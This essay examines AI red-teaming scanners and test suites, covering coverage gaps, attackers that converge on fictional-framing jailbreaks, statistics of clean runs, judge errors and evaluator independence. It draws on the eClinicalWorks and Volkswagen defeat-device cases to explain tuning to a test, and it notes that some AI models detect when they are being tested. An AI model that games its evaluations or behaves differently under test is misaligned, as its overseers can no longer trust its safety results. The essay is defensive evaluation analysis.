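In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) at Fujitsu compared the open-source scanners garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval in the second half of 2024. They counted about 35 types of attack, some of which overlapped. Only PyRIT carried out attacks over several turns of conversation, and CyberSecEval concentrated on insecure computer code. Only Giskard and PyRIT supported languages other than English.

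A deployer who ran both garak and PyRIT would therefore have covered noticeably more than one who ran only one of them. The tools omitted different things partly because they had different purposes, so this example is closer to the favourable case, in which the methods differ deliberately, than to one in which two vendors attempt the same thing.

The scanners also failed to recognize some of the attacks that succeeded when they ran them. The researchers labelled more than a thousand responses by hand and found that garak's automatic checks misclassified up to 37% of successful attacks. All deployers who use the same faulty check share this weakness, and a list of the attacks in the suite won't reveal it. These tools have changed a lot since then, so the comparison is mostly out of date, but it is a good reason to ask for a current one.

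### Attackers that keep using what works

The variety of attacks can also shrink within a single tool. Some researchers train an AI model to attack by rewarding it when an attack succeeds. Once the model finds a method that works, this reward does little to encourage it to try others.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (June 2026), Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other and found that the attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches. They tried two remedies that encourage more varied word choice, but neither restored much variety in strategy. Training with the larger of two attackers reduced the success rate of HarmBench's attacks on the defender by three quarters, but that of an older collection of jailbreaks by only about two fifths. The researchers think the narrow range of training attacks may explain the difference.

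Tava (2026) later reproduced the loss of variety in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. In each of three training runs, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and software measured how much the eight differed in meaning. By the end of training, the attacks had lost 37–39% of their variety. Over the same period, the success rate on the first attempt rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Requests framed as fiction or hypothetical questions grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% near the end.

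The true loss of variety may be smaller, because the attacks became longer during training and longer texts tend to look more alike on this measure. Comparing attacks of similar length reduces the estimated loss to 28–32%. Tava also decided when to stop training after seeing interim results, which can exaggerate an effect, and nobody checked the strategy labels by hand. The runs also differed, with fiction and hypotheticals making up 79% of last-round successes in one run and 32% in another.

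A scanner that breaks 80% of agents may be testing one kind of attack, such as fictional framings, extremely well and neglecting the rest. If 1,000 deployers use it to repair their agents, they will all be well defended against that kind of attack and perhaps little else. This matters for buyers because a higher attack success rate looks like a better product. There is no evidence here that commercial scanners have this problem, but a success rate alone can't rule it out.

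One solution is to reward variety directly. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) paired 14 kinds of harm with 11 styles of attack, such as role play and misspelling, to make 154 combinations. During training, they asked an attacker for a particular combination and gave a high reward only if the attack both succeeded and matched the request. They used four attackers that specialised in different styles, and archived the most effective attacks for each combination.

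Their method covered 96–98% of the combinations, depending on the model under attack. The next-best method that also trained attackers covered 74–80%. The extra variety seems to have weakened the attacks only slightly, if at all. Against Llama 3.1, both methods' attacks had an average harm score of about 0.7 out of 1 in the combinations each method covered.

These are good results, but the percentages refer to the researchers' own grid. The grid has a style for false claims of authority, which would include the customer who cites a manager, but none for instructions hidden in a delivery note. Wang and colleagues took their list of harms from Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter. If other vendors use the same list, their products will have the same gaps, however much they vary the attacks within it.

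### When the best choice for each is worse for all

Even if a shared suite is better than anything a deployer could write, it doesn't always follow that everyone should use it. A result about hiring shows why. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that hire from the same candidates, one after the other in random order. Each firm can use its own judgement or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

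If two firms use the same hiring algorithm, the one that hires second usually gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own judgement instead, it would bring new information to the decision. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that sharing an algorithm can leave both firms worse off even without an unusual event or sudden failure. Under two fairly natural conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, yet both would make better hires on average if neither used it.

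The result doesn't apply directly to deployers, because they don't compete for attacks as firms compete for candidates. Whether variety is better for deployers depends largely on whether they share what they find. Suppose a shared suite misses 5% of attack types, and independent private suites miss 10% each. If deployers keep their findings to themselves, the shared suite is better on average, because it leaves an average of 50 of the 1,000 deployers untested for a given attack, compared with 100 for private suites. If they warn each other promptly, the private suites are better, because an attack surprises them only if all 1,000 suites miss it.

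More recent work is less pessimistic about monoculture. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that several common objections fail. One of their points is that different algorithms make correlated errors anyway, so variety helps less than the simple models suggest. Real test suites would likewise share many of their omissions, so the calculation with 1,000 independent suites overstates the benefit of variety.

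Hedden and Raghavan don't find the worry that a single algorithm gives everyone one target to game a compelling reason to prefer variety, because people can also game one of several algorithms. They take objections about information more seriously, and find a lack of exploration perhaps the most compelling, because people who all rely on the same information may abandon a good option after a few unlucky results. A vendor could make this mistake by dropping a type of attack that rarely works on today's models. If next year's models are vulnerable to it, none of the vendor's customers will find out from the suite.

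They also point out that a shared algorithm can combine many different ones. In their hiring simulations, a combined algorithm did slightly better than having each firm use its own, and both did better than sharing a single ordinary algorithm. Vendors could likewise pool their tests. If each suite independently misses half of the hardest 20% of attack types, a pooled suite from five vendors would miss about 0.6% of all types (20% × 0.5⁵), compared with 10% for one vendor's suite. But somebody has to pay for the five suites, and vendors who sell tests may not want to give them to competitors.

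### What deployers gain by sharing a suite

The strongest argument for a shared suite is that many deployers would otherwise do no testing. Suppose that, without one, 600 of the 1,000 deployers would run no safety tests, and the other 400 would write suites that each miss 10% of attack types. On average, 640 deployers would be untested for any given attack, compared with 100 if they all used the shared suite. For the 10% of attacks that the shared suite omits, the number would rise only from 640 to 1,000. The figure of 600 is invented, but many companies have nobody whose main job is testing, so a free suite could plausibly have this kind of effect.

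Shared tests also make comparisons possible. A bank choosing between two support agents learns little if one supplier reports a 2% attack success rate on its own tests and the other reports 5% on different ones. If both suppliers run the same attacks with the same judge and the same number of attempts, the bank can at least compare the agents on those attacks. An evaluation generator that writes a new suite for each supplier loses much of this benefit.

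A shared suite is also easier to correct. When a vendor learns about instructions hidden in delivery notes, it can add tests for them once and send the update to all 1,000 deployers. Otherwise, each of the 1,000 teams would have to hear about the attack and write its own tests. Shared tests can be very effective at removing shared faults. Knight and Leveson used different inputs to check each of their 27 programs before accepting it, because a shared set might have filtered out the shared faults they wanted to study.

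The update protects only deployers who install it, rerun the tests and fix the failures they find. If the suite is public, attackers can also learn from the update about a method that still works against everyone else.

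## What a passed test suite proves

Passing every test in a suite is evidence that a system is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how often an unsafe system would have failed. A few hundred tests can provide good evidence against a common failure but almost none against a rare one.

### The odds after a clean run

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for this. Kaur works for the research arm of APIsec, a security vendor that might gain if companies distrusted free benchmarks. But Kaur defends benchmarks against critics who call them nearly worthless, and the mathematics is simple enough for anyone to check.

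Suppose a system's risk is either elevated or acceptable. If it is elevated, the system fails a share p of tests like those in the suite. If it is acceptable, the system fails a smaller share, rp, where r is between 0 and 1. Kaur's examples set r at 0.5, so a risky system fails twice as often as an acceptable one. The odds of elevated risk are the probability that the risk is elevated divided by the probability that it is acceptable. A clean run of n independent tests multiplies those odds by

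[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

The top of the fraction is a risky system's chance of passing one test, and the bottom is an acceptable system's chance.

If p is 1%, each passed test multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 0.99/0.995, lowering them by about half a percent. The odds halve after 138 passes and fall to a tenth after 458. If the shop's directors initially thought elevated and acceptable risk were equally likely, 138 passes would lower the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 33%, and 458 would lower it to 9%.

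Detecting rare failures takes far more tests. If p is 0.1%, a clean run of 520 tests, the size of AdvBench, multiplies the odds by only 0.77, which would lower the directors' 50% to about 44%. The drop is small because a system that fails one test in a thousand has a 59% chance of passing all 520.

| Failure rate of a risky system | Clean tests to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
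|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The more a mistake would cost, the further the odds of elevated risk need to fall before release. Kaur's rule is to release a system only when those odds are below 1/L, where L is the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of a needless delay. Suppose L is 2 when the refund agent can pay out up to $100. If p is 1% and the shop starts from even odds, it needs 138 clean tests. Raising the limit to $5,000 could make each failure 50 times as expensive, which would raise L to 100 and the number of clean tests needed to 915.

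The shop could also report an upper limit on the failure rate, which doesn't require choosing p and r. If the agent passes 200 fresh tests, the shop can be 95% confident that it would fail less than 1.5% of similar ones. If it passes 520, the limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. At that rate, a fraudster with 1,000 attempts could still succeed several times.

Comparing two systems takes more tests than most suites have. If one support agent fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a bank would need about 3,700 tests of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, Kaur puts the chance at about 23%.

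### Enough tests, realistic tests and results that generalise

According to Kaur, a test result supports conclusions about real use only if there are enough tests, the tests resemble what the system will meet in use, and the system's success extends beyond the particular prompts it saw. The formula covers only the number of tests.

Even that number can be misleading, because similar tests provide less evidence than independent ones. Statisticians estimate the effective number of tests by dividing the actual number, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. The 50 tests in the Bloom suite came from only ten scenarios, so m is 5. If the correlation were 0.5, the divisor would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the 50 tests would provide about as much evidence as 17 independent ones.

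To check realism, Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was about 0.18 among the benchmark prompts but less than 0.06 between those prompts and the real questions. This difference is limited evidence that the benchmarks are unrealistic, because the real questions were ordinary traffic and attacks ought to differ from that. Kaur acknowledges this and says no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist for a better comparison.

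Golchin and Wetter's rewording experiment is a good example of results that don't generalise. Adding more prompts in AdvBench's original style, however many, would not have shown how often the reworded requests succeeded.

A skilled attacker can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red team's campaign breaks 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the system is risky fall by a factor of nine, about as much as from 436 clean tests at a 1% failure rate. But if the campaign breaks 90% of risky systems and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. These hypothetical rates show why a scanner with a high attack success rate provides good evidence only if it also fails against safe systems. A vendor could estimate its scanner's success rate against risky systems by trying it on systems known to be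 unsafe, but Kaur finds that hardly any laboratories report such a figure.

### Clean runs after repairs

The formula no longer applies once a team has used the same tests to guide its repairs. It assumes that a risky system's chance of passing n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is true only of held-out tests. If the shop keeps repairing its agent until everything passes, risky and acceptable agents are both certain to pass eventually, so a clean run leaves the odds unchanged, however many tests there are.

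Suppose a risky agent fails 2% of tests and an acceptable one fails 1%. Passing 200 fresh tests multiplies the odds that an agent is risky by 0.13. Passing the 200 tests that guided the repairs leaves those odds unchanged if every agent is repaired until it passes. If only 90% of risky agents can be repaired enough to pass, but all acceptable ones can, passing multiplies the odds by 0.9.

Combining results from many deployers creates a similar problem. If 1,000 deployers each pass the same 200 tests, a vendor could advertise 200,000 passes. Treated as independent tests in the formula, these would cut the odds about 22,000-fold even for a failure rate of one in 10,000. But suppose the suite has no test for instructions hidden in delivery notes. An agent that obeys such instructions is about as likely to pass as one that ignores them, so one pass barely changes the odds of this weakness, and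 a thousand passes change them little more. An agent that resists visible injections may be slightly more likely to resist hidden ones, so its own pass may be weak evidence that it does. Other deployers' passes add almost nothing, because their agents all took the same tests.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities can establish that a model is capable of at least some task, but can't establish an upper limit on what it can do. Similarly, one reproducible $400 payout proves that the refund agent can be cheated, but no number of refusals can rule that out.

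### When the judge is wrong

These calculations also assume that the judge is always right. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable responses it passes. Suppose the refund agent really fails 1% of 1,000 tests, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90.

The agent fails 10 tests, and the judge flags 8.5 of them on average. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 990 acceptable responses, which is 99. The suite therefore reports 107.5 failures, or about 10.8%, and 92% of them are false alarms. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the general relationship, which in plain terms is

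reported rate = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × true rate.

Here that is 10% + 75% × 1% = 10.75%.

This imaginary judge would agree with people on 90% of responses, the top of the range that Microsoft reported for ASSERT's judges. Some real judges raise false alarms more often. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety in models that process audio, people checked 500 of a judge's verdicts. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. If the true failure rate were 1%, that judge would flag 14.5% of responses as unsafe.

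SARSteer notes that such a judge exaggerates danger, so its attack success rates are upper limits. That may reassure someone who only reads the score, but it is a problem for a team making repairs. If the shop fixes every real failure and nothing else, its reported rate falls only from 10.8% to 10%. If it instead changes the agent's style so that the judge raises half as many false alarms, the rate falls to 5.8% with no gain in safety. A team that keeps whichever changes improve the score will end up working mainly on style. Some of those changes could do harm. For example, if the judge tends to flag legitimate $60 refunds, the easiest way to lower the rate is to have the agent refuse them.

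The same judge is much more useful early on. If the agent truly fails 30% of tests, the judge flags 32.5% of responses, and 78% of those are real failures. As the agent improves, real failures become rarer, but the judge still flags about one in ten acceptable responses, so a growing share of its flags are wrong.

A team can try to correct the reported rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating the judge's error rates from a sample of responses labeled by people, then solving the equation above for the true rate. With the right error rates, this turns 10.75% back into 1%. But when failures are rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate changes the result a lot. If that rate is 9% instead of 10%, the corrected figure is 2.3%, and if it is 11%, the corrected figure is below zero. The shop would need people to label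 roughly 3,500 acceptable responses to know the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point. It would do better to have someone read the 108 flagged conversations, plus a sample of the others to look for missed failures.

False alarms can be even more common when attacks are persistent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 responses that a judge had marked as harmful during attacks on four open models. People agreed that 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful. They counted an answer as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't have worked, so a stricter standard would have confirmed fewer. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, which gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake.

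Automated checks can also miss nearly everything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, including for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automated release check flagged none of 100 conversations, but people who read them found 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, an AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the release check didn't use those notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. Lee's correction can't be applied to a check that never flags anything, because it divides by the difference between the check's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, which are both zero. This is one company's system, and other deployers' release checks may use their judges' notes properly, but it is worth checking that they do.

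### From test result to safety claim

Suppose the shop begins selling its refund agent to other shops. Its engineer notes that the agent passed all 200 tests on 3 November, after two rounds of repairs to fix failures, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The manager writes "100% on red-team tests" in the launch report and leaves out the repairs. On its sales page, the shop describes the agent as "tested against prompt injection" but doesn't give the number of tests or the kinds of injection. An insurer asks on a form whether the agent has passed adversarial testing, and the shop ticks "yes". After a complaint, a regulator reads the form and concludes that the shop took reasonable care.

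Nobody in this example lied, but the regulator can no longer tell that the clean run provided almost no evidence about the agent's safety. The insurer could have found this out by asking how many tests there were, whether anyone had used them to guide repairs, and whether a person had checked the judge.

Companies often leave out details when they publish test results. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of tests. Even where a developer gives both numbers, their meaning can be unclear. In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic counted four failures among 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each. The report doesn't give the number of bad responses among all 1,640, which would be closer to what users experience.

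Vendors know that people may read too much into their test results. Microsoft warns that an ASSERT evaluation "shouldn't be treated as a compliance certification or a substitute for human review". It adds that simulated conversations can miss failures that appear only in real use, and that AI judges can be unreliable when a policy distinction is subtle. These sensible warnings are in the launch post, which the shop's customers and insurer will probably never read. OpenAI said that Promptfoo's reports would help organisations "meet growing governance, risk, and compliance expectations for AI". The two companies don't strictly contradict each other, since a test record can reasonably form part of a compliance file. But a buyer who hears only OpenAI's statement could easily mistake a test report for a compliance certificate.

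*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating evaluators' findings as "evidence, not verdicts" and leaving insurers, courts and regulators to decide what follows from them. Each finding would list the version, the permitted uses and anything the evaluators left out, and it wouldn't automatically apply in another setting. Under this rule, the shop would need a new review of its record after switching to a newer model, and a customer who gave the agent a different refund policy couldn't rely on the earlier review.

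### When a model seller owns the test tool

Because OpenAI both sells models and owns Promptfoo, it could profit from tests that make its models look good. It could be slow to add attacks that its models handle badly, or it could make one of its models the default judge, and judge models tend to give higher scores to models similar to themselves. It could also train its next model on Promptfoo's attacks, which would raise the model's score without any change to the tool. Some of this could happen without bad intentions, because engineers who mostly try their tests on their own company's models will tend to write tests that suit those models.

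OpenAI's announcement of the purchase addresses part of this concern. The company promised to keep building the open-source project, so outsiders can read the code and notice what is missing. It also said that the testing built into its Frontier platform would come with reports that let customers document their tests and monitor changes. That should lead to more testing. But OpenAI made no commitment in the announcement about who decides which attacks to include, or about keeping Promptfoo's staff separate from the people who sell models.

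OpenAI also has good reasons to want tough tests, since a customer whose agent leaks data may leave. There is no evidence here that it has biased Promptfoo in its own favour. Researchers could check by running versions of the open-source tool from before and after the purchase on the same agents, and seeing whether those built on OpenAI's models scored better relative to the others in the later version.

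### Who pays the evaluators

A deployer has a conflict of interest too, because it chooses the test. Kalkar and colleagues compare this kind of arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. A deployer can do the same with free scanners. If an unsafe agent has an 80% chance of failing any one suite, and the suites' results are independent, a deployer that tries three has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one pass to report, up from 20% with one suite.

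The independence of outside evaluators, the apparent solution, came into dispute in autumn 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let them work inside the companies. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but said that pooled or government funding would be better. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give employee-like access to the nonprofit METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

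Publication and access are both disputed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

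Evaluators who depend on a company for access may soften their criticism even if it pays them nothing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who can examine their models, and that researchers who probe them risk losing access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). The incentive is clear enough, though her account is second-hand and the evaluators are anonymous.

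Some critics object to the evaluators' backgrounds instead. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum have overlapping staff and boards, and grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk. This is a concern mainly because people with similar training and ideas may overlook the same risks, much as similar test generators do, not because shared funding makes a finding wrong.

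*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safeguards from finance, such as public registers of conflicts and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. Kalkar and colleagues go further and propose a compulsory fund that companies would pay into. An independent administrator would choose the evaluator, whose pay wouldn't depend on the result, so a deployer couldn't shop for a lenient test. Their organisations work on AI evaluation and might benefit from such a fund, but their argument about incentives is still good.

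Lawmakers have started to require audits, though mainly of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Kalkar and colleagues list these measures, among others:

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Sets up a voluntary pilot with up to five verification organisations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
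| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets the state approve verification organisations, but requires no company to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Would require assessments of very large frontier developers twice a year |

None of these would force the shop to have its refund agent audited. Connecticut's pilot comes closest, because it covers AI systems as well as the models inside them. A company that passes can obtain "evidentiary support" that could help it in civil cases. That gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also to prefer an easy test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

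### Whether a pass makes people less careful

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when one feels better protected. It could cancel the benefit of a test suite even if the suite leads to real improvements. Suppose the refund agent mishandles 2% of requests and the shop's staff catch 80% of the mistakes in review, so mistakes get through on 0.4% of requests. The shop then uses a suite to cut the agent's failure rate to 1%, and the manager, reassured that the agent passed, ends the reviews. Mistakes now get through on 1% of requests, two and a half times as many as before.

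The closest evidence for risk compensation comes from credit ratings, and it is weak. Investors relied on top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages, and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed. This shows that people will trust a label that turns out to be wrong, but not that the label made them less careful. Professional investors may also behave differently from employees who check refunds.

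An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give two groups of staff the same agent decisions to review, tell only one group that the agent had passed a safety suite, and count the mistakes each group caught. In the shop's case, the benefit of the repairs would disappear if staff caught 60% of mistakes instead of 80%.

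## How product certification guards against tuning to the test

The regulator who read "yes" on the refund agent's insurance form could not tell whether the agent had passed fresh tests or had passed only after repairs. Regulators of cars, medical software and encryption have dealt with similar problems for decades, because the makers of those products also know roughly what the test will be. Some of their solutions would work for AI systems, but others require conditions that AI safety lacks, such as a single right answer to each test.

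### Who does the testing

Conformity assessment is the use of testing, inspection and certification to show whether a product meets stated requirements. In the lightest form, self-declaration, a manufacturer checks its own product and signs a statement that it complies. Most toys sold in the European Union carry the CE mark on this basis. The buyer can also do the testing, as when a bank tries to trick an AI support agent before signing a contract for it. For riskier products, the law often requires testing by an independent laboratory, usually one whose competence an accreditation body has checked. Authorities can also carry out surveillance by taking products off the shelf and testing them again.

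A shop that runs Promptfoo or ASSERT on its own refund agent is making a self-declaration, even though the tests come from someone else. The shop chose the tool, ran it, decided when to stop making repairs and picked the result to report, and the vendor never saw the agent. A toy maker that tests its own toys is also making a self-declaration, even if it buys its measuring equipment from a reputable company.

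Hiring an outside laboratory makes it harder to misreport a score, but a manufacturer that knows what is in the test can still design its product to do well on that test.

### Sixteen drug codes typed into a program

A 2009 American law offered doctors and hospitals federal money for adopting certified electronic health records. To get its software certified, a developer had to attest that the software met the government's criteria and pass tests run by an accredited, independent body. To meet one criterion, the software was supposed to look up standardised drug codes in a complete database. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the developer eClinicalWorks instead typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its software.

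This is the same kind of repair as the shop's instruction about Dana's kettle. It worked because the company knew which codes the test would use. If the certifier had asked for even one other code from the database, the software would probably have failed.

The government also alleged that the software didn't accurately record users' actions in its audit log, made it too hard to move patients' data to a competitor's product and, in certain situations, didn't reliably check for drug interactions. The drug-interaction fault is arguably the most dangerous to patients. A short, fixed test can easily miss a fault like this because it appears only some of the time.

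eClinicalWorks and several of its employees settled in 2017 for $155 million. Its three founders shared liability with the company for nearly all of that, and three other employees paid $80,000 between them. The settlement also covered alleged kickbacks to customers who promoted the product, so the figure isn't the price of the 16 codes alone. The government's claims remained allegations, and no court determined that the company was liable.

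The case began when Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, sued under the False Claims Act. The act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money, and Delaney received about $30 million. A reward like this is a strong incentive to report a company that tunes its product to a test, but it is available only if the government has paid for something. An employee of the refund shop who knew how narrow its repairs were would get nothing similar, unless perhaps the shop had sold the agent to a federal agency.

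The settlement also put the company under five years of oversight. It had to hire an independent organisation to assess its software quality controls and report twice a year. The company had to warn customers promptly about safety problems and let them get updated software free or move to a competitor without penalty. Reviewing how a company builds its software takes longer than checking 16 codes, but it is much harder to pass by entering the expected answers in advance.

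### Testing health software in real clinics

American regulators have since added tests of health software in real use. Congress ordered these tests in the 21st Century Cures Act, which it passed before the settlement, so they were not a response to the case. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, later wrote the detailed rules. According to ONC's *Real World Testing*, the tests are meant to show that certified products work in real settings, "rather than in a controlled test environment".

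ONC's *Certification Companion Guide* (2020) describes the requirements. Each year, developers must submit a testing plan that covers every type of clinical setting in which they market the product. They must later report the results, and both the plan and the report are public. A developer that finds its product no longer meets a criterion has 30 days to tell its certifier.

Such a test might well have exposed the missing lookup, since a working clinic would soon have prescribed a drug other than the 16 whose codes the company had typed in. But the developer designs and runs the test and chooses what to measure, so this is still a self-declaration, though a more public one. A company willing to type in those codes might also choose a flattering measure. The rules cover only whether products exchange data properly, so testing under them might not have caught the unreliable interaction checks.

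The government has since suspended much of this. ASTP/ONC's *Real World Testing Condition and Maintenance of Certification Requirements Enforcement Discretion Notice* (2025) excused developers from submitting plans for 2026 and limited the 2025 results they must report to the interfaces through which other software reads health records. The suspension lasts until the end of 2026 or until the government finishes revising the rules, whichever comes first. Its stated aim was to reduce burdens and costs. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposal from December 2025, would have permanently cut back the required plans and results.

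In October 2026, ONC issued a final rule that removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). ONC projected savings of $1.5 billion, but Landi noted in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) that the rule stopped well short of the overhaul first proposed. Developers pay for initial certification once but for real-world testing every year, so the testing is an obvious target when a government wants to reduce costs.

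### Cars that behaved differently in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect when they were being tested, as some AI models can. Regulators used to measure a car's exhaust mainly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds, which took about 20 minutes in Europe.

The US Environmental Protection Agency described Volkswagen's method in a notice of violation in September 2015. The engine software monitored the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory test, for example, the wheels turn on rollers but nobody steers. When the signals matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it weakened them, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level, depending on the type of driving. Regulators call software like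 this a defeat device. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had it.

Engineers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. They did this for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, and published the results in 2014. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit on rollers in the laboratory. A BMW X5 mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so the Volkswagens' excess emissions couldn't be explained by road driving alone being harder than the laboratory test.

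Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve them. It admitted the deception to American regulators in September 2015, and in January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

Deliberate fraud accounted for only part of the gap between laboratory and road. In 2014, the ICCT also published road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars from several manufacturers. On average, they emitted about seven times the European limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Some manufacturers, for instance, weakened their cars' emission controls in cold weather and argued that this protected the engine.

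Volkswagen did something similar in the software that replaced its original defeat device. The new version ran the emissions controls fully only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. The European laboratory test took place between 20 and 30°C. In July 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was a defeat device too, and that protecting the engine can't justify a device that would operate for most of the year.

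The temperature rule resembles what a deployer might do more closely than the original fraud does. It requires only controls that work well in the conditions the test covers, not a way to detect the test. The refund agent could similarly behave safely in English, in short conversations and against the attacks in the vendor's suite, but unsafely everywhere else, without anyone having planned it.

ICCT reports comparing official figures with drivers' records found that European cars used about 9% more fuel than advertised in 2001 and about 42% more in 2015. The laboratory test barely changed in that time. The ICCT attributed much of the widening gap to manufacturers making fuller use of the test's loopholes, such as favourable tolerances when measuring a car's resistance to motion.

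### Europe's move to the road

European officials began developing an on-road test in 2011, well before the scandal, and it became mandatory for new models in September 2017. A driver takes the car through towns and along country roads and motorways for 90 to 120 minutes while an instrument measures the exhaust.

The laboratory limit for diesels is still 80 milligrams per kilometre, but the law allows more on the road, partly because portable instruments are less precise. The law also reduced this allowance in stages to give manufacturers time to adapt.

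| Stage | Applies to new models from | Multiple of the laboratory limit | Nitrogen oxides allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT's 15 diesel cars | Before the road test | About 7 (measured) | No road limit; about 560 mg/km measured |
| First stage | September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Second stage | January 2020 | 1.43 | About 114 mg/km |
| Third stage | September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

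Even the first stage's limit was less than a third of the average the ICCT had measured. Roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing cars have since found much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier ones.

Traffic, weather and route vary from one test drive to the next, so a manufacturer can't tune its engine to a known sequence of speeds. It can still tune the engine to run clean only within the test's limits, which exclude extreme temperatures, high mountains and very aggressive driving. But most ordinary European driving falls within those limits, so a car tuned this way will be fairly clean for most people.

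Europe has also strengthened its checks after sale. Since September 2020, each EU country has had to test cars already on the market, with at least one check for every 40,000 vehicles registered there the year before. The European Commission can also run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per non-compliant car.

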